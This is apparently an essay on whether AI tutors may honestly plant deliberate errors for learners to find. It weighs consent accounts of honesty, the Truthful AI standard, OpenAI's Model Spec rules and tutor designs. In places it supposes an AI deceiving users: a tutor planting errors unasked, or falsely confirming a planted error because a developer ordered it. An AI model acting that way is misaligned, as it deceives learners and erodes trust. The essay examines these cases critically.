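Dr. K's finance students knew that he would lie to them. As far as the papers report, nobody told the children in the LUMI workshops that the software would plant false answers. The lectures seem more honest than the workshops, even though Dr. K told the lies himself and meant some of them to be hard to catch. The natural explanation is that his students had agreed to be lied to, if only by staying in the course after hearing the rules. Whether their agreement could make the lectures more honest depends on what honesty requires.

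### The argument from consent

The argument that a planted error can be honest has three steps:

1. To be dishonest with someone is to break a trust that she is entitled to place in you.
2. A learner who agrees to an exercise in which some of the tutor's statements are false, and in which her job is to find them, is no longer entitled to assume that each statement in the exercise is true.
3. So a false statement inside the exercise breaks no trust that she is entitled to, and the tutor is not dishonest in making it.

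Simpson (1992), in *Lying, Liars and Language*, argued that a liar intentionally says something untrue and insincerely invites trust. Nathan Howard and Nick Laskowski extend this idea beyond lying in a recent paper, "Honesty and Bad Faith." According to the University of Maryland's *Nick in Political Philosophy* (2026), they compare dishonesty to cheating, or breaking the rules of a game, and think being honest requires upholding those rules.

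Stairs (2024), in *Nicholas Laskowski*, gives examples of how this applies to speech. Bob tells Alice that Carl will be out of town this weekend, though he doesn't believe it. Alice is entitled to assume that Bob believes what he says, because people couldn't tell each other anything useful if hearers couldn't normally assume this. Bob has therefore broken her trust. In another example, an acquaintance in a grocery store asks Fran how she is, and she answers "Fine" despite a raging migraine. Her answer is also false, but the customs of polite conversation let people set the rule aside in such cases, so she hasn't broken any trust he was entitled to. If custom can suspend the rule without anyone mentioning it, an explicit agreement at the start of a lesson should be able to do so too.

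The word "entitled" matters because people often expect things that nobody owes them. The UAF Center for Teaching and Learning describes teachers who unsettle students by making the same option correct for five multiple-choice questions in a row. Students may feel tricked because they expect the answers to be spread out, but nobody promised them that, so on this account the teacher hasn't been dishonest.

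The agreement also gives the learner reason to expect that the tutor has described the exercise truthfully, will keep the errors inside it and will tell her at the end which statements were false. A tutor that violates any of these expectations has cheated, even if she consented to every false statement.

### What poker players agree to

*Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) discusses how Howard and Laskowski's account applies to a bluff in poker. The bluff is dishonest if we treat it as an assertion, because it breaks the rules of assertion, but honest if we treat it as a move in the game, because the other players trust you to play poker and bluffing is part of poker. Stacking the deck would be a dishonest way to play.

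Strictly, this is weaker than the third step of the argument, because the bluff is still dishonest under one description. That is less of a problem for a tutor that announces its errors. If the tutor has just told a learner to check every line, it isn't inviting her to rely on any particular line, so it isn't asserting that line.

Players can disagree about what a game permits. *Honour Among Thieves*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a poker player who claimed to have four aces when he held a seven and a six. His opponent folded, then was furious when he saw the cards. The article says his anger made sense, and compares poker to boxing, where fighters agree to take punches during the bout but not before it, after it or between rounds. Many poker players would say that such talk is part of the game. A tutor can avoid this kind of dispute by telling the learner beforehand what sorts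 of false statements to expect.

*The Moral Poker Face* rejects an argument that bluffing in everyday life is permissible, partly because people in everyday situations don't know that bluffing is part of the game. Similarly, a pupil who has read only that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't know that deliberate errors are part of the lesson.

Howard and Laskowski hold that you act honestly toward someone when you follow the rules of the activity and so live up to the trust she is entitled to, and dishonestly when you break those rules and are to blame for it. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues accept much of this account but think it depends too heavily on what people are already entitled to. In their view, an act is honest insofar as it gives the other person good reason to trust you to cooperate in achieving the activity's purpose, and dishonest insofar as it gives her reason to distrust you. These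 are the reasons a well-meaning bystander who knew all the facts would consider in advising her, whether or not she knows them herself.

Their example is Connor, who notices that a contract gives him 17% of his new business partner's profits when they had agreed on 16%. He points this out, although checking her contract isn't his job. She wasn't entitled to be told, so Howard and Laskowski's definition doesn't cover what he did, but Connor has clearly been especially honest and given her a reason to trust him more.

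Both accounts approve of a tutor that announces it will plant errors and reveals them on time, but they can differ about one that announces errors and never reveals them. If Lemoine never told his students which topic he had made up, he still kept the rule he had announced. But the students were presumably there to learn the subject, and leaving them with a false belief about it gives them a reason to distrust him as a teacher. Howard and Laskowski could reply that teaching also has unspoken rules, including that teachers correct their own false statements.

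The accounts also differ about lies that do good. Suppose a murderer asks where his victim is hiding, and you lie. Howard and Laskowski's definition doesn't count this as dishonest, because you aren't to blame. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues call it dishonest but justified, which seems a better description for teaching. A large benefit to pupils might be a good reason to hide an error, but it wouldn't make hiding it honest.

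An agreement covers only the people who know about it. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues imagine three friends going climbing, one of whom, Bella, is always 15 minutes late. Moritz says they will meet at 16:15. Kin knows that he means 16:30 and is saying 16:15 so that Bella arrives on time. Moritz has been honest with Kin but dishonest with Bella. Similarly, Dr. K would have been honest with most of the class but dishonest with a student who had missed the first lecture.

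Telling someone about a deception afterward also doesn't mean they agreed to it. In another of their examples, a negotiator deceives both an ally and an opponent during a meeting, then explains to the ally that the plan required it. The ally has reason to trust the negotiator as a business partner, but also to doubt what she says in future, because she has shown that she will deceive a friend for a good cause. A tutor that hides an error and later explains that it was for the pupil's good would leave the pupil in much the same position as the ally.

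### Where the permission ends

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that conversation works because people follow a *cooperative principle*, with each person saying what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. When the purpose is to exchange information, speakers should give as much information as is needed and no more, avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack evidence for, stay relevant, and be clear. Grice recognized that conversations with other purposes might need other rules.

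Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that honesty in speech means following the whole principle, not only avoiding falsehoods. They cite a story in which St Athanasius's persecutors rowed up to him on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed on. He said nothing false but misled them by telling them less than they needed to know.

An error-finding exercise is for practice, and it requires an exception only to the rule against saying false things. The tutor still has to tell the learner what she needs to know to take part, such as whether every exercise contains an error. The errors should be relevant, since a learner practicing decimals gains little from a false statement about who invented them. They should also be clearly wrong, because a learner who accepts a line that is right on one reading hasn't really missed an error.

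Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add a rule they call *Consideration*, which forbids saying something if you have reason to think the listener, given her stakes, would consider your evidence too weak to rely on. For example, Norma has read a weather report and reasonably believes it won't rain. Bob is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain, and asks her whether it will rain. Norma knows that she is sometimes wrong and that Bob wouldn't want to risk his safety on her ordinary belief, so she shouldn't simply tell him it won't rain. She could if he only wanted to know whether to take an umbrella on a short walk.

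Applied literally, this rule would forbid every planted error, since no learner would rely on a statement she knew the tutor had made up. The exercise is an exception only because the tutor isn't offering the statement for her to act on. The exception no longer holds when she might act on it anyway. A nursing student who misses a false dose in a practice exercise may lose nothing if the tutor corrects it a minute later. But if she is doing the exercise on the bus to a hospital shift and gets off before the correction, she could give a patient the wrong dose. She agreed to the exercise in both cases, but that can't make the error acceptable in the second, especially since the patient never agreed to it.

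Nejati-Mehr and colleagues judge speakers by what they have reason to believe, so a tutor that couldn't have known about the shift might not be dishonest. But its designers can predict that some students will study on the way to work. They should choose errors that would do little harm to anyone who believed them.

The rule also applies when the tutor reveals the planted errors. A tutor that knows it sometimes makes accidental errors shouldn't say that everything else in the lesson was correct, because a learner may rely on that claim more than on anything else it has told her. It can say that it planted no other errors.

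### Requiring the AI to be truthful

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, propose a stricter standard. They distinguish two properties an AI system might have:

truthful: if the AI states S, then S is true

honest: if the AI states S, then the AI believes S

They prefer truthfulness, partly because it is hard to check what an AI believes, if it believes anything. They also worry that if developers required a system to be honest in this sense but rewarded it for saying false things, it might come to believe them. A tutor that came to believe its planted errors could no longer give the correct answers in the reveal.

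No AI is always right, so in practice Evans and colleagues would prohibit *negligent falsehoods*, statements that an AI should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. The AI's reasons for making the statement wouldn't matter. A tutor that states in its own voice that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 seems to fail this standard completely, because it can tell that the statement is false and its good intentions are no excuse. Evans and colleagues also want penalties to rise sharply for claims that any well-informed person would recognize as far from the truth. Planted errors are often claims of this kind, since the reveal works best when nobody can dispute it.

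But Evans and colleagues allow fiction and explanations so simplified that they are strictly false. They say that if an AI first states that it is about to tell a story, its sentences are not false when taken together with that caveat. A caveat given today doesn't normally cover a falsehood told next week, when the listener would naturally think the story is over.

An announcement that some of the next ten explanations contain deliberate errors is a caveat of this kind, but it is less straightforward than the one before a story. The learner is supposed to believe the correct explanations and reject the others, whereas nobody has to sort the true sentences in a fairy tale from the false ones. Evans and colleagues would interpret an ambiguous statement by how listeners are likely to take it. A learner who has understood the announcement should take each of the ten explanations as either correct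 or a planted error, so the exercise seems to meet their standard, at least while she keeps the announcement in mind.

Even if this stretches the idea of a caveat too far, Evans and colleagues would consider tightly controlled exceptions for useful falsehoods. They suggest that an AI could then be required to be truthful about when it might say false things, which they call *meta-truthfulness*. An announced error could qualify, but a hidden one, or one covered only by a general warning, could not.

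Someone who also rejects the exception can still have the tutor use only attributed errors. "Sam says that 0.25 is larger" is true within an exercise that openly presents Sam as a fictional student. On current evidence, this sacrifices little learning, because the decimal trials that found benefits a week later used errors of this kind. However, learners lose practice in doubting the tutor itself. The tutor could replace some of that practice by showing real mistakes from other systems and saying, "An AI model gave this answer. Is it correct?" The learner then practices checking AI-written work, and everything the tutor says in its own voice is true.

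Being truthful in this sense isn't enough for honesty, as Athanasius shows. Laskowski makes a similar case in a chapter that, according to MINT's *Book Chapter*, defends AI that is honest, not merely truthful, and rebuts Evans and colleagues in detail. A tutor that used Sam to mislead a pupil about what her classmates think could be dishonest even if each sentence met the narrow standard. Evans and colleagues accept that we should also want AI to avoid misleading people, but they think that is harder to define and enforce.

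Dividing the work between two programs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one program gives the tutor a false claim, and the tutor repeats it without any sign that it is false. Evans and colleagues compare such a system to a company whose spokesperson sincerely says something that other staff know is untrue. We might well say that the company lied. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a detective who takes a pill that makes him believe the earth is flat, so that he can pass a flat-earth society's lie detector test. He is sincere while the pill works, but his sincerity is part of a plan to deceive the society.

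### Five ways the agreement can fail

It is enough for a learner to agree to a type of error, provided the tutor keeps to it. She hasn't consented to each error and might object to a particular one, but asking her about each would give away the answer, and poker players don't approve each bluff either. *When Lying, Hiding and Deceiving Promotes Learning* discusses software that gives students false information about their progress so that they will finish a task they might otherwise abandon. A student who has agreed to look for wrong steps in algebra hasn't agreed to be misled about her progress. The tutor's description of the exercise therefore needs to cover the subject, who will appear to make the errors and roughly how common they will be. If the description itself is false, as when Dr. K announced a lie and told none, the students have agreed to a different exercise from the one they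 get.

It may also be unclear where the exercise ends and ordinary help begins. *The Game You Are in* (Herzog, 2017) describes two engineers, Anne and Bert, whose companies are negotiating a joint product. Bert is careful not to reveal his budget while they discuss money. Later they look at the prototypes and talk excitedly, as fellow engineers, about how to solve the remaining problems. Anne casually remarks that one solution might work, depending on how much he wants to spend, and he tells her. She hasn't said anything false, but she has taken advantage of his belief that the negotiation was over.

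Herzog calls this misleading someone about the game she is in. People decide how careful to be based on the kind of conversation they think they are having, and those who don't know the conventions are easiest to mislead. A beginner with an AI tutor is in a similar position, especially if the same chatbot also helps with her homework and gives her advice about friends. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues point out that an AI can have trouble telling when a user has moved from one kind of conversation to another. The tutor should therefore mark the start and end of the exercise, keep a visible sign on the screen throughout, and treat any doubtful case as ordinary help. Mistaking an exercise for ordinary help spoils one question, which is less harmful than giving a false answer to someone who wanted a true one.

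The case is harder when a learner sincerely asks during the exercise, "Is that right?" She may want a hint, or she may have stopped playing and want to know. If the tutor answers "yes" about a planted error, it makes a new false statement in reply to a direct question, and she has no reason to think the rules cover it. Evans and colleagues consider follow-up questions very important because people can use them to uncover anything misleading in an earlier answer. They want AI systems never to lie to protect a previous mistake.

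The tutor can keep the exercise going at first by replying, "That's what you have to decide here. Shall I stop and tell you?" It must say this about correct statements too, or the reply will reveal the errors. Evans and colleagues recommend the same consistency when an AI declines to reveal private information. If the learner says yes or that she needs to know, the tutor should tell her. Some learners will use this to avoid thinking, but it matters more that they can get a true answer whenever they want one.

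When a school or parent agrees to planted errors on a learner's behalf, the tutor can still be dishonest with the learner. In an example from Howard and Laskowski, retold by Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, an accountant promises the boss to lie to the auditors, and does so. Keeping that promise is honest with the boss, but the auditors are still deceived. Similarly, a tutor that plants errors at the school's request is honest with the school but dishonest with a pupil who doesn't know about them. Adults can decide whether the exercise is suitable for a child, and their permission may be required, but it doesn't change what she thinks the tutor is doing. Somebody also has to tell her about the errors in words she understands. If she is too young to follow the explanation, the tutor should mark the errors.

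Finally, a learner may leave before the reveal. The comparison with poker doesn't help here, because a player who folds isn't owed a look at her opponent's cards, whereas the learner came to find out what is true. Evans and colleagues suggest that an AI's promise about its own behavior should usually count as a negligent falsehood if the AI doesn't keep it, unless something unexpected happens. A child closing an app at dinnertime is predictable, so by this standard a tutor's promise to correct the error would usually be a negligent falsehood, even though the tutor meant to keep it and the child chose to leave.

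So the tutor should promise only corrections it can deliver. It can correct each error before introducing the next, and show the learner any correction she missed as soon as she returns. Some learners will never return, whatever they agreed to, and the designer can only make sure that the errors they leave with are harmless. This is another reason to avoid planting false doses.

### Whether the error has to be hidden

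The consent argument shows at most that a planted error can be honest, not that the tutor should hide one. If pupils learn as much from an error marked as wrong, hiding it risks giving some of them a false belief for no educational gain, and the designer needs another reason to hide it.

Teachers do say false things without asking for students' consent. In *Benign Manipulation in Education*, Inon (2022) recalls telling students that he was sure they could do something when he wasn't, and that the angles of a triangle always add up to 180°. The claim about triangles is true on a flat surface, but a triangle drawn on a globe can have three right angles. After one of his first days of teaching, Inon thought he had never lied so much in a day.

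Inon proposes judging such *benign manipulation*, as he calls it, by its consequences, by how it affects both people's understanding of the situation, and by whether it breaches the trust between them, rather than assuming it is wrong. Suppose a tutor secretly plants an error about decimals. Pupils may learn something by catching it, but any who miss it may come away with a false belief. All of them misunderstand what the tutor is doing and have reason to trust it less if they find out. If the tutor announces that there will be errors, the pupils know what it is doing and it keeps their trust, though some may still miss an error until the tutor reveals it.

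A better case for secrecy comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Emile*, which Inon also discusses. Emile doubts the value of astronomy, so the next day his tutor takes him for a walk and arranges for them to get lost. Emile ends up hungry, thirsty and crying, close to the town of Montmorency but unable to see it, and the tutor then teaches him to find his way. The method would have failed if Emile had known, but the tutor could have taught navigation without secrecy by giving him a map of the forest and a prize for getting home.

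Some people who defend lying to students are defending methods that the students are told about. The astronomer Phil Plait, in *Lying for skepticism*, thinks that lying to teach skepticism is acceptable under "very specific circumstances," and his example is Dr. K's announced lies. Berkun, in *Why Teachers Should Lie (to promote critical thinking)*, supports the claim in his title with Postman's first-day speech. Neither example supports planting errors that students don't know to look for.

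Iinatti and Huhtala (2025) hold in *Can regulated (dis)honesty be pedagogically justified in democratic education?* that truthfulness and honesty are essential to democratic education but have gray areas, which they consider in light of educators' responsibility to protect students. Protection might justify keeping some frightening facts from a young child, but it is much harder to see how believing that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 would protect a learner.

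The research so far gives little support for hiding errors. None of the trials described earlier compared marked errors with hidden ones in the same lesson. The closest evidence is Große and Renkl's study of probability problems, which suggests that marking errors may also help beginners learn.

The best reason to conceal errors is still that learners need practice in noticing them, and they get most of that practice even if the tutor announces that it has planted some. An adult who enjoys looking for well-hidden errors can reasonably choose to do so without proof that it teaches her more, just as she can choose to play poker. A school that sets the exercise for a whole class needs better evidence, because the pupils who miss the errors didn't choose to take part.

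Announcing the errors could spoil only one skill, which is staying alert when nothing seems wrong. A learner who knows that the next ten explanations contain errors will read them more carefully than she reads an ordinary answer. The tutor could instead ask for her consent to plant a few errors at some point during the term and correct each one soon after she reads it. The errors would then still surprise her. But because she couldn't tell when she was in the exercise, she would have to doubt every explanation for months, including the ones she needs for her homework. A compromise would be to plant errors only in one weekly review session.

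## What OpenAI's published rules imply for a tutor

A weekly review session with planted errors needs a model that will run it. A tutoring company that doesn't train its own model has to use somebody else's, which comes with its maker's rules about honesty. OpenAI (2025) publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. They cover ChatGPT and the products that other companies build through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets their software exchange messages with a model. OpenAI calls these companies developers.

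These rules are more permissive about planted errors than the argument from consent. A developer can instruct the model to tell a learner something false, even if the learner doesn't know about the instruction.

The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they don't always behave that way. In the October 2026 version, OpenAI still concedes that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, adds that only practical use can show how closely they follow it. Researchers have started to measure this, for example in *SpecEval* (2025).

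### Who can override which rule

OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority. From highest to lowest, the levels are:

- Root: rules that nobody can override in a conversation. Most are prohibitions, for example on conduct that could cause people direct physical harm.
- System: rules that OpenAI can vary between products, or between users of different ages.
- Developer: instructions from the company that built the application.
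- User: instructions from the person typing.
- Guideline: defaults that context alone can change.

OpenAI also assigns its own rules to these levels. Someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing, but a developer or user can override a user-level rule only with an explicit instruction.

If the developer's and the user's instructions conflict, the model should follow the developer's. Suppose a tutoring company tells the model never to state anything false, and a learner asks it to plant errors. The model should decline, even though the errors would be for her benefit.

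### The rule against lying

One of the Spec's rules is "Do not lie." The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral in "morally wrong or offensive" situations* quoted the rule when OpenAI introduced it in early 2025. The model should not make "intentionally untrue statements" or mislead by "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth."

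A planted error could break both halves. The statement "0.25 is larger, because 25 is larger than 7" is intentionally untrue, and until the reveal the tutor also withholds the fact that it is wrong.

But the rule has only user-level authority, as Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, so a company or a learner can turn it off with an instruction. The October 2025 version also doesn't count invented facts as lies when the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. This exception largely overlaps with what Anthropic calls "performative assertions," such as lines spoken in character.

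A planted error complies with the Spec only if somebody has explicitly permitted a lie or the statement was never a lie. An announced error arguably fits the exemption for invented facts, though imperfectly, because the learner still expects the other explanations to be true. A company that wants to plant errors would be safer explicitly instructing the model to do so than relying on it to apply the exemption.

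### What OpenAI has changed since

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles to guide how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the model should engage with teenagers in a "respectful and transparent manner." eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* adds that the chatbot will set clearer expectations about what it can do.

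Most of these principles deal with dangers such as self-harm and sexual role-play, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have written them with maths lessons in mind. Still, a tutor that secretly gives a 14-year-old wrong answers is hard to describe as transparent. The principles don't cover younger children, because ChatGPT is only for people aged 13 and over. The pupils most likely to believe that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 are about nine or ten, so they would use an OpenAI model only through another company's product.

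In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A tutor that plants errors will have created some of those premises itself. For example, a pupil who missed the error about 0.25 might ask a few minutes later whether 0.125 is larger still. The tutor should then correct the original error at once, because she is now reasoning from it.

OpenAI made its biggest revision to the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, reorganizing it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the change was made because more capable models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes honesty as being truthful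 about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

A secretly planted error can both support and undermine a pupil's agency. She may understand decimals better afterward, but she didn't choose the exercise. This would be a hard case for the model, and blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

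Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The order of authority is essentially the same, and users can still explicitly override user-level rules. But OpenAI adjusted some defaults, so a company that plans to rely on an override should check the current wording of the rule against lying.

### Five situations

The table applies the October 2025 rules to five situations a tutor might face. Some verdicts follow directly from the text, and others are inferences that OpenAI might dispute.

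| Situation | May the tutor say something false? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The learner asks for planted errors | Yes | The text |
| A company orders them and tells learners | Yes | The text |
| A company orders them and doesn't tell learners | Yes, unless the error is dangerous or amounts to manipulation | The text for the permission, inference for how far the limits reach |
| The model decides alone that an error would help | No | The text |
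| The learner asks mid-exercise whether a line is true | It may decline to answer, but a false "yes" needs its own explicit order | Inference |

In the simplest case, a learner types, "Explain how to compare decimals, and put in three mistakes for me to find." This explicit user instruction overrides the rule, but only for three mistakes about decimals. If she had only said that she wanted to get better at catching AI mistakes, that would be a hint, which can't override a user-level rule. The tutor should respond to the hint by offering the exercise.

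OpenAI's rules also permit planted errors when a company orders and announces them. The company should tell the model both to make false statements and to withhold which ones are false, for example: "In each review session, make two of your ten explanations wrong, and don't say which until the learner has judged all ten." The model could follow a vaguer order, such as "use erroneous examples," without saying anything false, by showing Sam's mistakes and marking them as wrong. It should probably do so, since only an explicit instruction overrides the rule against lying.

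The model may not have access to the tutor's announcement that it will plant errors if that announcement appears on a sign-up page. OpenAI points out that a model working through the API can't determine whether there is a separate user, or how its messages relate to what that user sees. The tutor should therefore make the announcement in the conversation, so that the learner reads it just before the exercise and the model has a record of what she was told.

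If the company orders the errors and tells learners nothing, the model's obligations hardly change, because the company's explicit developer instruction still overrides the rule. The remaining limits come from other parts of the Spec. A false drug dose could lead to direct physical harm, which root-level rules are meant to prevent, so a company shouldn't be able to order one for a nursing student. OpenAI also says it won't allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. That might rule out a history tutor that secretly taught a false account of an election, but applying it to one wrong sentence about decimals that the tutor corrects a minute later would be hard to justify.

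OpenAI holds itself to a stricter standard in its own consumer products. In ChatGPT, customization and personalization should never override any principle above the guideline level, including the rule against lying. This probably means that nobody but the learner may customize ChatGPT to lie to her. Taken literally, it would also stop her from asking for planted errors, but that can't be the intention, since user-level rules exist partly so that users can change them. It is less clear how this applies to a "custom GPT," a version of ChatGPT that someone outside OpenAI has set up, because OpenAI treats that person as a developer too.

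This commitment doesn't cover schools. OpenAI encourages organizations that run ChatGPT subscriptions for their members to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. A pupil who uses ChatGPT at home may therefore have more protection from hidden errors than one who uses it through her school.

### A model that decides for itself

Suppose nobody has mentioned planted errors, but the model decides that one would help. For example, it might suspect that a pupil's correct answers hide a misconception about decimals, which a false explanation might expose. Even if the model is right, nobody has instructed it to lie, so the rule against lying applies.

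An instruction to pursue a general goal doesn't explicitly permit lying to achieve it. For example, a company might tell its tutor to "do whatever helps pupils learn most," and a capable model could find studies showing that errors help, but the tutor still wouldn't have explicit permission to lie. Remembering that a pupil enjoyed an error hunt last month shouldn't count as permission either. It gives the tutor a good reason to suggest another, but not to start one unannounced.

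The October 2026 version addresses the underlying problem more directly. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency and risks paternalism when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should think about what the user might want after reflection and raise it with them, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their decision as one they have already made.

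That seems right for tutoring, and the drawbacks are small. The tutor can ask, "Would you like me to make some mistakes for you to catch?" It can also just ask the pupil to compare 0.25 with 0.7.

### "Is that line right?"

A learner's question in the middle of an exercise is harder because the answer depends on who set up the exercise and what she means by it.

If the learner set up the exercise herself, her original request and her later question have the same authority. Under the Spec, a later message replaces an earlier one at the same level if it contradicts the earlier message or makes it irrelevant. So if she sincerely says "Stop, I need to know if this is right", the exercise ends and the tutor should answer truthfully.

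But a bare "Is that right?" might be part of the game. When the model can't easily tell a follow-up question from a change of subject, OpenAI wants it to lean toward assuming that the earlier context still applies, if that is plausible, using clues such as how much time has passed. This is sensible for most conversations, since people hate repeating themselves, but a tutor that plants errors should instead treat doubtful cases as requests for ordinary help.

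The tutor can avoid the dilemma by declining to answer and offering to stop the exercise. If the learner comes back the next morning and asks about the same line, the gap strongly suggests that she has left the exercise, and the tutor should answer.

When a company sets up the exercise, its instructions outrank the learner's question. If it tells the tutor not to reveal any errors before the end, the tutor has to withhold them. The tutor can do that by declining to answer, so this instruction doesn't explicitly permit it to say that a planted error is correct. But if the company wrote, "If learners ask whether a planted error is correct, say that it is," then under the October 2025 rules the model should apparently obey, at least where the error is harmless. The tutor would then lie in answer to a direct question, and the company would not be obliged to honor a learner's request to stop the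 exercise.

### Permission that doesn't come from the learner

Under the Spec, permission from either the learner or the company is enough, but the argument from consent requires the learner's own. A model with only the company's permission can therefore follow the Spec fully and still be part of a dishonest lesson.

OpenAI says it gives developers so much freedom because it trusts that companies that impose overly restrictive rules on their users will lose out to competitors. This is a reasonable argument about restrictions, because users notice them. If a tutor refuses to discuss history, people will be annoyed and can switch to another. But a pupil who misses a planted error has no reason to complain, because as far as she knows the tutor is working well. As OpenAI acknowledges, she usually can't see the developer's instructions either, and in many cases her school chose the tutor for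 her.

A more serious defense is that developers need exceptions to the rule for products such as customer-service bots and murder-mystery games, but neither requires permission to lie to people who expect the truth. A customer-service bot can keep company information confidential by withholding it. The murderer in a game has to deny the crime, but players know that suspects lie, so the denials fall under the exemption for invented facts.

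OpenAI could therefore let developers override the two halves of the rule to different extents. A developer could still tell the model to withhold information, but could tell it to make false statements only if users had been told to expect them. Announced error hunts and almost all fiction would still be allowed. The change would mainly restrict researchers with ethics approval for studies that require deception, and OpenAI could exempt them.

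This proposal's weakness is that a model can't check what users have been told. It might refuse to voice a harmless puppet because nothing in the conversation showed that the puppet was pretend. It might also believe a company that falsely claimed to have told its pupils about the errors. But the company would have had to lie, and anyone who later read its instructions to the model could compare them with what pupils saw on the screen.

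A company must also follow OpenAI's separate usage policies, which set out how people should use ChatGPT and the API. These policies may prohibit the company from giving an instruction even if the model should obey it.

### When the software changes the answer

All of this assumes that the tutor's model knowingly makes the false statement, which the model on the Auckland platform didn't do. The platform asked the model to put a bug in a working program, and the model did. Nobody lied in that exchange, because the broken program went only to the platform, which had asked for it. The student was misled when the platform showed her the program as the assistant's reply, and no rule about what a model may say applies to that step.

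OpenAI lets developers send the model a conversation that includes "assistant" messages the model never wrote. A developer could therefore plant a bug in a student's program and label the altered code as the model's own work. If the student then asks whether her program is correct, the model might find the bug and apologize for a mistake it didn't make. The apology would be sincere, but she would come away with a false belief about why the code was wrong.

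The October 2026 version adds a note on indirect action, described by Mowshowitz, which says a model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden task. That would stop a tutor from asking another model to write a false explanation the tutor wasn't allowed to write itself, but it wouldn't stop a company's own software from altering a reply on its way to the learner. A company that alters replies should at least tell the model which ones, so the model can answer truthfully when a learner asks what went wrong.

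## How a tutor could be built and trained to plant errors

A tutor that plants an error has to keep the correct answer for the reveal and for any learner who asks. Where the answer is kept depends on what produces the error. A separate program can insert the error, the company can write instructions (a prompt) telling the tutor's model to make one up, or the company can train a model to plant errors.

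| Design | Where the correct answer is | What can identify the error as planted | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate component inserts a checked error | In the component's records, next to the error | The component, and the model if it receives the record | The model doesn't receive the record and treats the error as its own mistake |
| A prompt tells the model to plant errors | In any notes the model writes before it answers | The model, while the instruction and notes stay in the conversation | The model adds an accidental error, or loses track of which statement was false |
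| Training teaches the model to plant errors | Nowhere, unless training also teaches the model to write it down | Possibly nothing, since a planted error leaves no record | The habit spreads to ordinary answers |

The Auckland platform used a separate component. For decimals, a few lines of ordinary code can confirm that 0.7 is larger than 0.25 and store that fact next to the planted false sentence. But a component works best on prepared material, and it may have nothing ready when a learner brings her own homework.

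A prompted model can plant an error in almost any topic, but its output is harder to check. If the model is prompted to make two of ten explanations wrong, it might get a third wrong by accident, then reveal only the two it planted.

Most companies should probably combine these two designs. The model proposes errors, and a separate component checks them, stores the corrections and returns this record to the model before the learner sees anything. Training a model to plant errors makes sense only if prompting doesn't work well enough, since training carries a risk that the other designs avoid.

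### Making a mistake that a pupil would make

A model that simply tries to be wrong may produce an answer no pupil would give. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, describe a method called MISTAKE, which checks that a wrong answer and a misconception imply each other. One of their examples asks for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10. The range is the largest number minus the smallest, so the correct answer is 27. The method has four steps:

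1. A language model proposes three wrong answers, such as 17.
2. A second model looks at the 17 and infers a misconception, here that the range is the largest number in the list.
3. A third model receives the question and the misconception, but not the 17 as the answer to aim for, and works through the problem as a pupil with that misconception would.
4. The software compares the results. If the simulated pupil also answers 17, the example gets extra weight in training.

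A vague misconception usually fails this check. For the wrong answer 2, the second model might infer only that the pupil "does not find the largest number minus the smallest number." That is true, but it fits many wrong answers, so the simulated pupil might subtract the last number from the first and get 12. Ross and Andreas keep such examples at a lower weight and discard those in which the simulated pupil gets the right answer. They then train the second and third models on the results and repeat the process.

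Ross and Andreas tested MISTAKE on school mathematics questions for which expert teachers had written the wrong options and labeled the misconceptions. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved 92.4% of the questions but chose the answer that matched a given misconception only 66.3% of the time. Training with MISTAKE raised the accuracy of a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, at matching answers to misconceptions from 40.8% to 44.4%. Ross and Andreas call this a 9% improvement, which is correct in relative terms, but the gain is only 3.6 percentage points.

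The check improved the wrong answers themselves more. The share that matched one of the experts' wrong options rose from 22.6% to 37.1% for Llama and from 44.7% to 49.0% for GPT-4.1. Some answers that didn't match may still be realistic, since the experts wrote only three wrong options per question.

The check would be almost useless for comparing 0.25 with 0.7, because every misconception that produces a wrong answer produces the same one, 0.25. A better question would ask whether 0.21 or 0.0021 is larger, or whether they are equal, because different misconceptions lead to different answers.

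Passing the check also doesn't show that many pupils hold the misconception. Models' own mistakes can hint at which misconceptions are common. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared models with real students on 3,202 multiple-choice questions. When a model answered wrongly, it chose the students' most common wrong answer about 50% to 59% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. That is useful for a new topic, but for decimals a designer can use Stacey and Steinle's data on thousands of children.

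### Cleaner than students' errors

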